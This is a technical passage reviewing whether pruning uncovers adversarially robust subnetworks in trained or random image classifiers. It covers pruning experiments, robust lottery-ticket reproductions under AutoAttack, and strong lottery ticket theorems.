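Every robust subnetwork of an image classifier described so far came from a search on attacked or noisy images, so the search itself could have created the robust features. Pruning without adversarial examples is a stricter test of whether a standardly trained network already computes robust features. If it does, pruning it for some other reason might uncover them too.

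### What a search on clean data could find

The toy host from the first section, which adds up one robust coordinate and 100 weak ones, shows when pruning on clean data alone could find a robust subnetwork. Suppose the search may keep at most k of the 101 weights and always finds the mask with the highest clean accuracy. Up to k = 59, that mask keeps only the robust coordinate, because adding up to 58 weak ones adds more noise than signal. At k = 60, the best mask keeps the robust coordinate and 59 weak ones. Its clean accuracy is 95.1%, slightly higher than with the robust coordinate alone, but its robust accuracy is only about 7%.

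A tight limit on the number of weights can favour robust features even when pruning uses no adversarial examples, if the robust features need few weights and the fragile ones need many. Otherwise, nothing in a search on clean data favours robust features, so the search can miss them even if the host network computes them. Success in the stricter test would support the selection account, but failure would be only weak evidence against it.

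The pruning method also affects how much a success would prove. Magnitude pruning without retraining chooses the mask from the sizes of the weights alone, so the mask uses no further information from the training images. A mask search for another goal, such as accuracy on new kinds of images, learns from data but keeps the weights fixed. If the remaining weights are retrained after pruning, robust features may form during that retraining rather than already being present in the original network.

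There is little evidence on magnitude pruning alone. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-50 trained on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Without attacks, the full network was 84.4% accurate on the kind of picture left out of its training. Accuracy was 84.3% after removing 40% of the weights and 46.9% after removing 80%, so the robust accuracy of the more heavily pruned network on those pictures can be at most 46.9%.

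### Pruning followed by retraining

Most of the older studies retrained the network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, began with linear classifiers, for which the effect of an attack is easy to calculate. If the classifier predicts the sign of w · x, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can move the score w · x by

ε · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attack of length ε can move it by ε · ‖w‖₂. A classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 has the same ℓ2 norm as one with a single weight of 1, but its ℓ1 norm is ten times as large. Sparsity should therefore help against ℓ∞ attacks but not necessarily against ℓ2 attacks. Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers of handwritten digits behaved this way.

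For deep networks, they prove that randomly deleting more weights lowers an upper bound on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. A perturbation changes the prediction only if it closes that gap, so a lower rate of change should make the network more robust. But pruning can also narrow the gap, which the theorem does not cover. The proof also assumes the remaining weights stay fixed, whereas they retrained those weights in the experiments.

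In those experiments, Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the rest on clean data. They tested two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. They also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks already available online. DeepFool, the ℓ2 attack in the table, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, so a larger value means the network is more robust.

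| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average perturbation length, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 is more robust than the full network under one attack and less robust under the other. The pruned LeNet-5 is less robust than its full network under both attacks.

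Clean accuracy tracked such changes poorly in a related experiment. Guo and colleagues trained LeNet-300-100 with a penalty on active neurons instead of removing weights. As the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer rose from 45% to 76% and then 95%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9% and then fell to 21.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points throughout.

Guo and colleagues did not use PGD, and neither did Jordao and Pedrini (2021), the other favourable study in the 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. Jordao and Pedrini removed filters and layers and then fine-tuned the networks on augmented images, but this fine-tuning could have improved robustness without any pruning. They also report that removing a single filter sometimes improved robustness without any change to the other weights.

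The review also reports negative effects. In an unpublished 2018 study, Wang and colleagues pruned standardly trained networks. The pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals on clean images but less robust under FGSM, and neither the pruned networks nor the originals withstood PGD. According to the review, the results conflict because pruning weakens robustness when researchers skip the retraining. If that is right, the favourable results are weak evidence about what the original weights already computed.

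In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruned networks against PGD. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four standardly trained architectures, fine-tuning the networks as they pruned. They created adversarial images by attacking the full networks, then tested the pruned networks on the same images. On CIFAR-10, a full ResNet50 had 7.8% accuracy under PGD, and versions without the filters with the smallest ℓ2 norms had between 7.1% and 8.3%. They conclude that pruning neither helps nor harms robustness.

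Their attack was too strong to reveal a moderate improvement. It used ε = 0.3, which is about 76 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255, so even a network that resists attacks at that limit would probably fail. But reusing attacks made for the full network favours the pruned one, because attacks aimed directly at the pruned network could do more damage.

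That may also explain an exception in their results. Removing 10% of the filters by a different criterion raised DenseNet121's accuracy under PGD from 7.1% to 18.4%, but with 20% removed, accuracy was only 6.8%. The attack images may have transferred badly to the network with 10% removed.

### Subnetworks that ignore a spurious cue

Some researchers have searched biased networks for subnetworks that ignore misleading cues. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour. Every image in one half of the training data followed this rule, and 90% did in the other half. The test images had random colours. A network with standard training was only about 58% accurate on them because it relied heavily on colour.

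Zhang and colleagues then froze this network and used some of the randomly coloured images to search for a mask that classified the digits. They tested the resulting subnetwork on the rest of the images. It recognized digits much better than the full network, so a mask was enough to overcome most of the bias.

A second search, for a subnetwork that recognized colours, found one that used more of the first-layer weights than the digit subnetwork did. This resembles the toy example, where the fragile evidence is spread over many weights and the robust evidence needs only one.

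The search did not use adversarial examples, but it used a close equivalent, randomly coloured images. Colour does not predict the digit in these images, so any mask that relies on it has a high loss. *SFP* (2023) similarly notes that the search had full access to data from outside the training domains. The search may therefore have built the digit features it needed, and the same doubt applies to robust subnetworks found with attacks.

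Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the structure of such a subnetwork helps in training. They trained the full network, searched for a mask, and retrained the subnetwork from the same initial weights. When the search again used information about the test domain (the "oracle" version), the subnetwork did much better than the full network. Their practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, searches with only the training data and also improved accuracy under changed conditions. Because the weights are retrained, however, this improvement does not show what the biased network had already computed.

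De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) later report, in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, a method that extracts less biased subnetworks from standardly trained models without using an unbiased training set or retraining the weights. They describe these subnetworks as already existing in the models, which applies the selection account to bias.

Like the masks that ignored word overlap on HANS, a subnetwork that ignores a spurious cue does not necessarily resist attacks. A cue is spurious if it stops predicting the label under new conditions, whether or not a small perturbation can reverse it. Recolouring a digit, for example, is a large, visible change that does not depend on the network.

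We can separate the two properties in the toy example by adding a colour coordinate that, like the robust one, is always +1 or −1. It matches the label 90% of the time in training but only half the time in the test domain. A mask that keeps only the 100 weak coordinates drops colour, so it is equally accurate in both domains, but it still fails under attack. A mask that keeps only colour is 90% accurate in training, with or without the attack, but no better than guessing in the test domain.

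### A mask for new domains, tested under attack

Sazdar and colleagues searched for masks that generalize to new domains, then tested the resulting subnetworks against attacks. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on all but one domain of a dataset such as PACS, whose domains include photographs, paintings and cartoons, and used the remaining domain for testing. They then froze the weights and batch normalization statistics and trained only the mask, so any difference in robustness must come from the mask. In several of the adversarial searches, the difference may have other causes.

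The method, Domain-Aware Pruning, gives each weight a learned number λ that sets its probability of staying in the mask. It adjusts this number according to whether the training domains agree about the weight. For each of the K domains, the method computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weight. It then compares the gradients' signs in every pair of domains:

S = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ), summed over all pairs m < n

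The search replaces λ with λ − αS, where S is averaged over time and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With three training domains, S is −1 if all three gradients have the same sign and +1/3 otherwise. If the signs were random, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and S would average zero. The search becomes more likely to keep a weight whose gradients agree more often than that.

The search uses labelled clean images from the training domains and no attacks. The table shows accuracy under PGD for the full network and for the subnetwork that keeps 20% of its weights. OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes.

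| ε | PACS, training domains | PACS, new domain | OfficeHome, training domains | OfficeHome, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% → 96.2% | 84.4% → 85.2% | 82.0% → 78.3% | 67.3% → 62.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% → 91.4% | 61.7% → 75.9% | 56.2% → 66.3% | 39.3% → 47.6% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% → 85.0% | 46.1% → 65.0% | 39.2% → 54.6% | 24.8% → 36.1% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% → 69.3% | 24.4% → 46.2% | 19.1% → 34.5% | 11.6% → 19.8% |
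| 4/255 | 15.7% → 40.7% | 11.7% → 21.9% | 8.0% → 15.2% | 5.3% → 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% → 12.4% | 4.4% → 4.1% | 2.5% → 4.1% | 1.9% → 2.3% |

The gains are large for small perturbations. On the PACS training domains, the subnetwork at ε = 4/255 is about as accurate as the full network would be at 1.8/255, judging by interpolation, so the mask roughly doubles the perturbation size the network can withstand. This is the best evidence so far that a mask found without adversarial examples can make a standardly trained network more robust.

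Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights specific to one domain may also be the ones that attacks exploit. They acknowledge that disagreement between domains and sensitivity to perturbations are different quantities. They also ran the search without the domain score, but compared only accuracy on new domains, not robustness. The gain in robustness might therefore come from any long mask search on clean data, even one that doesn't favour weights on which the domains agree.

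The attacks were fairly weak. PGD took five steps at the two smallest values of ε and ten at the others, with a step size of ε/2, and the comparison does not include AutoAttack. The search may also have made the subnetwork more confident, which can weaken PGD. A stronger attack could therefore shrink the gains at small ε. FGSM would have been far more misleading, because at 8/255 the full PACS network had 65.1% accuracy under FGSM and 5.7% under PGD.

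At 8/255, little robustness remains even under this form of PGD. The best accuracy, 12.4%, is slightly below the 14% expected from guessing among seven equally common classes. Sehwag and colleagues' search with adversarial examples reached 43.5% at the same limit in a standardly trained VGG16. The datasets and architectures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most robustness at this limit depends on using attacks in the search.

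## How the results held up under independent tests

Researchers have since repeated the search in randomly initialized networks, tested the subnetworks with AutoAttack, and usually found robust ones again. But even with the same architecture, dataset and fraction of weights kept, robust accuracy differs by up to 25 percentage points between papers. The choice of attack explains only a small part of such differences.

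### How a test can overstate robustness

An attack can stop too early: five PGD steps of 1/255 from the original image change each pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack never reaches the limit when ε = 8/255. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 methods for pruning networks while keeping them robust. By their count, 17 of the original papers relied mainly on PGD and did not use AutoAttack, although only a few of the 26 methods predate AutoAttack. Three papers used fewer than ten attack steps.

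Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if the gradient points it in a poor direction. PGD usually starts from a random point, but the attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) adapts its starting direction to the network. This change alone lowered the robust accuracy of one published defence, Feature Scatter, from 52.98% to 38.08%, while three other defences lost about a point or less. Feature Scatter had scored slightly higher than one of those three under ordinary PGD, but it scored 13 points lower with the new starting direction. So a test can rank two networks in the wrong order even when it uses the same attack on both.

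A defence that makes random choices needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. If the network changes between queries, a gradient computed on one version may be useless against another. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. (2025) recommend testing new defences with more than the customary attacks, because those can make a defence look better than it is. They also found coding errors that kept some attacks from running to completion.

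### AutoAttack in the original experiments

Fu and colleagues tested their tickets with AutoAttack. The table compares the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with those under two weaker attacks.

| Network | PGD-20 | CW, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 50.19% | 48.99% | 46.39% |
| Ticket with 20% of the weights | 48.11% | 45.03% | about 42.5% |

The gap between the ticket and the trained network is about twice as wide under the other two attacks as under PGD-20. Still, a random network with most of its weights removed had more than 40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is far above chance.

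A table of earlier tests in *Adversarial Pruning* lists robust scratch tickets as tested only with PGD. The entry is wrong, because Fu and colleagues also used the AutoAttack, CW and Bandits attacks.

### A new search with much lower accuracy

Piras, Pintor and colleagues reviewed the earlier tests and also ran their own. They found usable code for 11 methods, pruned the same architectures with each, and ran AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the full test sets. The table shows clean and robust accuracy when 10% of the weights remain.

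| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet18 | SVHN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust scratch ticket | 60.92% / 14.31% | 75.81% / 26.99% | 79.89% / 34.15% | 88.74% / 43.99% |
| HYDRA | 76.74% / 43.34% | 78.31% / 43.81% | 90.95% / 44.12% | 87.89% / 45.85% |
| FlyingBird | 80.69% / 46.49% | 76.72% / 43.95% | 92.60% / 39.81% | 91.05% / 49.04% |

HYDRA and FlyingBird both train the weights adversarially. FlyingBird also removes and restores connections during training. The benchmark used only the standard training images for HYDRA, without the extra images Sehwag and colleagues had added.

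In the benchmark on CIFAR-10, HYDRA, which has trained weights, leads the randomly weighted ticket by 29 points in ResNet18 and by 17 points in VGG16. These gaps are larger than one would expect from training the weights. When Fu and colleagues adversarially trained the weights of their tickets that kept 1% to 20% of the connections, robust accuracy rose by at most 3.52 points. HYDRA also uses different masks, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

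The SVHN results with VGG16 are much closer to the original claim. The ticket is within two points of HYDRA, although its weights have never been trained. With only 1% of the weights, it is slightly more robust than HYDRA (41.25% to 40.30%) and has higher clean accuracy (88.42% to 80.85%).

### Was it the attack or the search?

*Adversarial Pruning* reports a gap of about 15 points when trying to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results published by Fu and colleagues, and asks for the original checkpoints, the files that store the finished networks. It does not specify whether the gap is in clean or robust accuracy. Because of this reproduction problem, the low CIFAR-10 results do not mean that AutoAttack broke the original tickets.

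The new ResNet18 ticket has a clean accuracy of 60.92%, about 14 points below the 75.34% average for Fu and colleagues' ResNet18 tickets with 3% to 10% of the weights. Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, so this gap shows that the search went differently.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack accounts for a much smaller loss. For other pruning methods, Piras, Pintor and colleagues report robust accuracies about 1.7 to 6.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Fu and colleagues' 20% ticket lost 5.6 points, and the new ticket's robust accuracy is another 28 points lower. Keeping 10% of the weights instead of 20% can hardly explain much of that gap, since the original 10% ticket was more robust than the 20% ticket under both CW attacks.

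Two other papers report AutoAttack results for the same kind of search. Liu and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' method while studying random networks with weights of +1 and −1. Piras and colleagues ran it again in 2025 to test S2AP, their change to the search, and the table gives their results without S2AP. All the results are for a random ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Search | Weights kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
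|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 2021 | 20% | 79.30% | about 42.5% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 67.72% | 33.58% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | 10% | 69.32% | 34.42% |
| *Adversarial Pruning*, 2024 | 10% | 60.92% | 14.31% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 1% | – | 31.98% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | 1% | 66.19% | 32.66% |
| *Adversarial Pruning*, 2024 | 1% | 48.90% | 15.16% |

With 1% of the weights, the 2022 and 2025 results are less than a point apart, and the 2024 result is less than half of either. This is fairly good evidence that something went wrong in the 2024 search in ResNet18, especially as three people worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, and the 2025 result with 10% of the weights was 20 points higher.

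In VGG16, by contrast, the robust accuracy of the 10% ticket fell from 26.99% in 2024 to 13.17% in 2025 on CIFAR-10, and from 43.99% to 18.78% on SVHN. The 2025 CIFAR-10 tickets in VGG16 classified only 18% to 30% of clean images correctly, so the search had failed to find accurate networks even without an attack. On SVHN, the 1% ticket had 20.06% clean accuracy and 19.68% robust accuracy. About a fifth of the SVHN test images show the digit 1, so a network that always predicts "1" would have about the same clean and robust accuracy, because no perturbation could change its prediction. The 1% ticket's robust accuracy therefore probably doesn't reflect any ability to recognize digits.

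Both papers used AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, so the test cannot explain these reversals. Their HYDRA results agree much better. With 10% of the weights on CIFAR-10, HYDRA's robust accuracy for ResNet18 was 43.34% in the 2024 paper and 46.76% in the 2025 paper. For VGG16, it was 43.81% and 43.07%. Searches in randomly initialized networks are evidently far more sensitive to the details of the setup than HYDRA is.

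The 2025 search by Piras and colleagues differed from the original search by Fu and colleagues in several settings. It ran for 20 epochs instead of 160 and generated perturbations with ten PGD steps instead of seven. It also used the TRADES loss, which is the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for how much the attack changes the network's output. Finally, its algorithm sets the starting scores in proportion to the weights, a method that cannot rank random weights of equal size.

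The short search seems the most likely reason why the 2025 ResNet18 ticket with 20% of the weights is about nine points less robust than the original. A random host can't yet classify images, so the search has to start from scratch, in an eighth of the time. Piras and colleagues left random hosts out of their ImageNet experiments because accuracy without further training was too low after a moderate number of epochs. But the short search can't fully explain the VGG16 result, because the same 20 epochs produced reasonable masks in trained hosts.

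Both papers report new searches, and neither tested the tickets that Fu and colleagues had found. Running AutoAttack on the original checkpoints would show whether the published accuracies are right. Repeating the 160-epoch search with several random seeds would show how reliably it finds such tickets. A failed search does not settle either question.

### Trained and random hosts under AutoAttack

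The 2025 experiments also allow a fairer comparison with HYDRA. Piras and colleagues measured HYDRA's subnetworks before retraining the remaining weights, so those weights still had their values from the host's adversarial training. The searches in trained and random hosts used the same length, loss and attack. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. WRN28-4 is a wider relative of ResNet18.

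| Weights kept | ResNet18, adversarially trained host | ResNet18, random host | WRN28-4, adversarially trained host | WRN28-4, random host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.56% | 33.58% | 50.31% | 34.55% |
| 10% | 47.41% | 34.42% | 47.75% | 33.53% |
| 5% | 45.55% | 34.90% | 46.97% | 34.40% |
| 1% | 35.15% | 32.66% | 34.57% | 29.56% |

Subnetworks from the adversarially trained networks are more robust at every share of weights kept, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' ranking and extends it to AutoAttack. Their lead is about 15 points in both architectures with 20% of the weights, but it shrinks to 2.5 points in ResNet18 and 5 in WRN28-4 with 1%.

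One explanation is that a mask which removes 99% of the weights destroys most of what the host had learned, so the search starts almost from scratch with either kind of host. Random hosts would lose little as the mask gets sparser because they had learned nothing. The large lead at 20% may partly reflect the short search, which favours hosts that are already robust. Neither paper searched a host with standard training, so natural tickets have not had a comparable test.

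### Switching between tickets

Fu and colleagues' defence picks a ticket at random for each image, so the attacker does not know which one to attack. This relies on perturbations transferring poorly between tickets. They found that perturbations made for one ticket often fail against another from the same randomly initialized network that keeps a different fraction of the weights.

A defence that switches between tickets can be weak even when attacks transfer poorly between them. In the earlier toy example, suppose one ticket adds up weak coordinates 1 to 50 and the other adds up 51 to 100. Each is right 92.1% of the time without an attack and 7.9% with one. An attack on the first ticket changes only its own 50 coordinates, because the others don't affect its output, so the second ticket stays at 92.1%. If the attacker and the defence each choose a ticket at random, the defence is right half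 the time. But an attacker who changes all 100 coordinates at once lowers the accuracy of both tickets, and therefore of the defence, to 7.9%.

The defence can still help if no single perturbation fools all the tickets. Let cᵢ be 1 when ticket i classifies the image correctly and 0 when it does not. For n tickets, chosen with equal probability,

min over δ of (1/n) Σ cᵢ(x + δ) ≥ (1/n) Σ min over δ of cᵢ(x + δ)

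On the left side, the attacker must choose one perturbation for all the tickets, whereas on the right side the attacker can choose the worst one for each ticket. So if the attacker gets one try per image, switching is at least as robust as the tickets are on average. In the toy example the two sides are equal, so switching doesn't improve robustness.

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 57.59% for the switching defence under an adaptive attack designed to account for the random choice. Robust accuracy was only 51.92% under AutoAttack, so their adaptive attack was not the strongest available and 57.59% overstates the defence's robustness. The AutoAttack figure is still 5.5 points above the adversarially trained ResNet18 and about 9 points above the single 20% ticket.

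The AutoAttack result is hard to interpret because the test counts an image as misclassified as soon as any of its four attacks succeeds. Unlike a fixed network, which always gives the same answer for the same input, a randomized network draws a new ticket each time and has to be right on several draws. Some of the drop from 57.59% to 51.92% may come from these repeated draws rather than from better perturbations.

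If the other tickets are about as robust as the 20% ticket, the inequality implies that the defence's accuracy against a single try is at least about 42%. The adaptive attack shows that it is at most 57.59%. The adversarially trained ResNet18's accuracy of 46.39% is within this range, so we can't tell from the experiment whether switching between tickets would beat ordinary adversarial training under the best possible attack. The 2024 and 2025 papers tested only single tickets, so they do not narrow the range.

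An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has a further advantage. If a perturbation fools two of five tickets, the defence classifies the image correctly 60% of the time on one try, but has only a 0.6% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

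## Why a large random network must contain a robust subnetwork

Searches for robust subnetworks in random networks have had uneven results, but such subnetworks must exist when the random network is wide enough. According to the strong lottery ticket theorems, pruning a large random network can produce an almost exact copy of any smaller network of a given shape. If the smaller network is robust and the copy is close enough, the copy is robust too.

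### Copying a network by pruning

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a large random network, the host, contains a subnetwork that approximates a given target network. The target has l fully connected layers with the ReLU function σ(a) = max(0, a) between them. The host has 2l layers, and its weights are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With high probability, some mask makes the host's output differ from the target's by at most η for every input of Euclidean length up to 1. The required host width grows polynomially with the target's width and depth, the input dimension and 1/η.

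The host needs twice the depth because two of its layers replace one layer of the target. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v turns an input x into v · σ(ux). To imitate a connection of weight w, the proof uses the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx)

and keeps two hidden units, one for each term. In both, the product uv must be close to w. If the layer is wide enough, chance supplies two such units for every connection in the target.

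Relying on a single random weight to match each target weight is inefficient, though. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of a given target weight, so finding one takes about 100 tries. Finding one within 0.0001 takes about 10,000.

### Adding up several random weights

In 2020, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*) and Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (*Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*) independently found a construction that needs a much smaller random network. Both groups add up several random weights to approximate each target weight.

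Suppose the candidates are 0.7, −0.3, 0.45, −0.9 and 0.2, and the target is 0.4. The closest single candidate is 0.45, but a mask that keeps 0.7 and −0.3 gives exactly 0.4. The five candidates have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.075 of one of their sums. If the mask can keep at most one candidate, the closest value can be as far as 0.2 from a target in that range.

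Each new candidate doubles the number of subsets. With these five, the nearest sums to a target of 0.3 are 0.25 and 0.35, each off by 0.05. If we add a sixth candidate, −0.56, the mask can keep 0.7, −0.3, 0.45 and −0.56, which add up to 0.29.

Choosing the best subset is known as the subset-sum problem. Pensia and colleagues rely on a 1998 theorem by George Lueker about random candidates. It applies to n independent draws, uniform between −1 and 1, with

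n ≥ C · log(2 / min(η, δ))

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is then within η of some subset's sum. Improving the precision from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of candidates, instead of multiplying it by 100. In a ReLU network the candidates are the products uv, and the mask picks one subset for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

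Orseau and colleagues build each target weight by adding up smaller weights, much as a fraction can be written in binary as a sum of halves, quarters and eighths. This method needs many small weights, so they draw the host's weights from a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|.

### The exact bound

Pensia and colleagues' theorem covers targets of the form

f(x) = W_l σ(W_{l−1} … σ(W₁x))

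where layer i has dᵢ₋₁ inputs and dᵢ outputs. Each matrix Wᵢ must have a spectral norm of at most 1, which means that no layer can lengthen its input. The host has 2l layers, and all its weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. To replace layer i of the target, it has an extra hidden layer of

C · dᵢ₋₁ · log(dᵢ₋₁ · dᵢ · l / min(η, δ))

units. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every target f of this shape has a mask m for which

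‖f(x) − g(x; m)‖ < η for all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1

Here g(x; m) is the output of the masked host. A single random host therefore contains copies of all such targets at once.

Orseau and colleagues compare their bound with that of Malach and colleagues for a target network with ten layers of 100 units, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The table converts their figures from units per target weight to units per added layer and includes the formula above, with a natural logarithm.

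| Theorem | Random weights in the host | Units in each added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Uniform | up to 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Orseau and colleagues | Density proportional to 1/\|w\| | up to 6.3 million |
| Pensia and colleagues | Uniform | about 1,600 × C |

The logarithmic factor is close to the smallest possible. A host with N weights has at most 2ᴺ masks, and targets more than 2η apart need different masks because no masked network can be within η of both. Pensia and colleagues count such targets and conclude that a two-layer host needs a width of at least order d · log(1/η) to approximate every linear map from d inputs to d outputs within η.

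### From a close copy to a robust one

The theorems are about approximation, but a short derivation extends them to robustness. Let f be a robust network and g a subnetwork of the random host, with fⱼ and gⱼ as their scores for class j. Suppose that each score of g is within η of the same score of f on every input z that the attacker can reach from x. The margin of f at z is its score for the correct class y minus its highest score for any other class:

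M(z) = f_y(z) − max over j ≠ y of fⱼ(z)

For any wrong class j, it follows that

g_y(z) − gⱼ(z) ≥ (f_y(z) − η) − (fⱼ(z) + η) ≥ M(z) − 2η

If M(z) is greater than 2η throughout the perturbation ball, g gives the correct class its highest score everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation can change its prediction.

For instance, suppose the attacker's best perturbation leaves f with a score of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.6 for the runner-up. If η is 0.1, the copy's scores are at worst 0.8 and 0.7, so it still classifies the input correctly. If η is 0.2, the scores could be 0.7 and 0.8, and the attack could succeed.

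The copy must closely match the original network on every input in the ball, because an attacker would look for inputs where it doesn't. Pensia and colleagues' theorem provides this match for all inputs of length up to 1. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can have a length of up to √3072 ≈ 55.4, so one would first divide every image, attacked or not, by √3072.

It follows that the subnetwork's robust accuracy is at least the share of test images on which the target's margin stays above 2η.

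The limit on the spectral norm makes the margins smaller. Layers in a trained network may well lengthen their inputs. In a ReLU network of this form, we can divide each layer's weights by its spectral norm without changing any prediction, but this also divides the scores and margins by the product of the norms. With ten layers of norm 3, the margins shrink by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and η must shrink by the same factor.

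Malach and colleagues' bound grows with 1/η², so the host would need about 3.5 billion times as many units. The logarithm in Pensia and colleagues' formula rises only from 16 to 27 in the ten-layer example. The logarithmic bound therefore matters a good deal for robust targets, whose margins under attack may be small.

The argument does not depend on robustness, so the same random network also contains copies of fragile networks of the same shape. This is relevant to whether its robust features existed before the search.

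### Dense random networks are fragile

The full host is usually not robust at all. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for fully connected ReLU networks with normally distributed weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has one output, and its sign is the predicted class. For any fixed input x with d coordinates, following the gradient flips the sign after a distance of order

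‖x‖ / √d

up to a logarithmic factor. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is 1.8%. If the image's root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is also 0.5. The usual limit of ε = 8/255 allows perturbations up to 1.74 in ℓ2 length, more than three times that length. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this comparison is rough.

A single layer shows where the distance comes from. If the weights w are independent standard normal variables, the output w · x is typically about ‖x‖ in size, and the length of w is about √d. An attacker who moves x directly against w changes the output by about √d per unit of distance, so the output reaches zero after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. The proof for deep networks shows that the gradient stays large near x while the output stays small.

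In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use the single layer to explain why the distance is essentially the smallest possible. By their account, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) replaced the condition of shrinking layers with a much milder one, and Montanari and Wu then removed it. Daniely and Mehalel extend the result to random convolutional networks, proving that one gradient step on the order of this distance flips the output with at least 95% probability, provided the image has few values near zero.

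Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and does not cover the batch normalization or skip connections of a ResNet. It therefore does not strictly apply to the host networks in the image experiments.

A random network's answers are arbitrary, so flipping one doesn't really create an error, but Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so ‖x‖/√d = 1. Gradient descent found most adversarial examples within a few units.

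### Why a mask can escape these proofs

The proofs assume the weights are independent of the input, but searching for a mask breaks that independence. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates, all equal to the label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear host has random weights of +1 and −1, and 52 of them are positive. When y is +1, the host's score is 52 − 48 = 4, which has the correct sign. An attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.1 can lower the score by 10, to −6.

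| Classifier | Score, no attack | Score under attack, ε = 0.1 | ℓ2 distance to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host, all 100 weights | 4 | −6 | 0.4 |
| Random mask, 26 positive and 24 negative weights | 2 | −3 | 0.3 |
| Mask keeps the 52 positive weights | 52 | 46.8 | 7.2 |

Here ‖x‖/√d is 1, so the host is about as fragile as the theorems predict. Removing half the weights at random doesn't help. Keeping only the positive weights makes the classifier robust, but choosing that mask requires knowing that the coordinates agree with the label, and a search gets that information from the data.

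Part of Daniely and Schacham's proof still holds when someone chooses what to remove after seeing the data. They show that a random layer with many more inputs than outputs still responds strongly to changes whichever inputs one deletes, as long as a fixed share remains. In the example, the gradient's length falls only from 10 to 7.2. The other half of the proof, that the score is small, no longer holds, because the mask removes the weights that cancelled the rest and so raises the score from 4 to 52.

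The theorems also allow rare exceptions, and a search has an enormous number of masks in which to look for them.

### Finding the mask

These theorems don't guarantee that a search will find a good mask. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general, because an efficient method would also solve learning problems that researchers believe are intractable. This hardness result concerns the worst case, and the search may be easier on image data.

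The proofs describe how to build a mask, but the method requires already having the target network. Pensia and colleagues tried this with a two-layer network that had learned to classify handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. They used an optimization program to approximate each of its 397,000 weights with a subset of random numbers. This took 3,725,871 random numbers, about nine per weight, and 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The copy was as accurate as the original. To copy a robust network this way, someone would first have to train it, so the method can't replace adversarial training.

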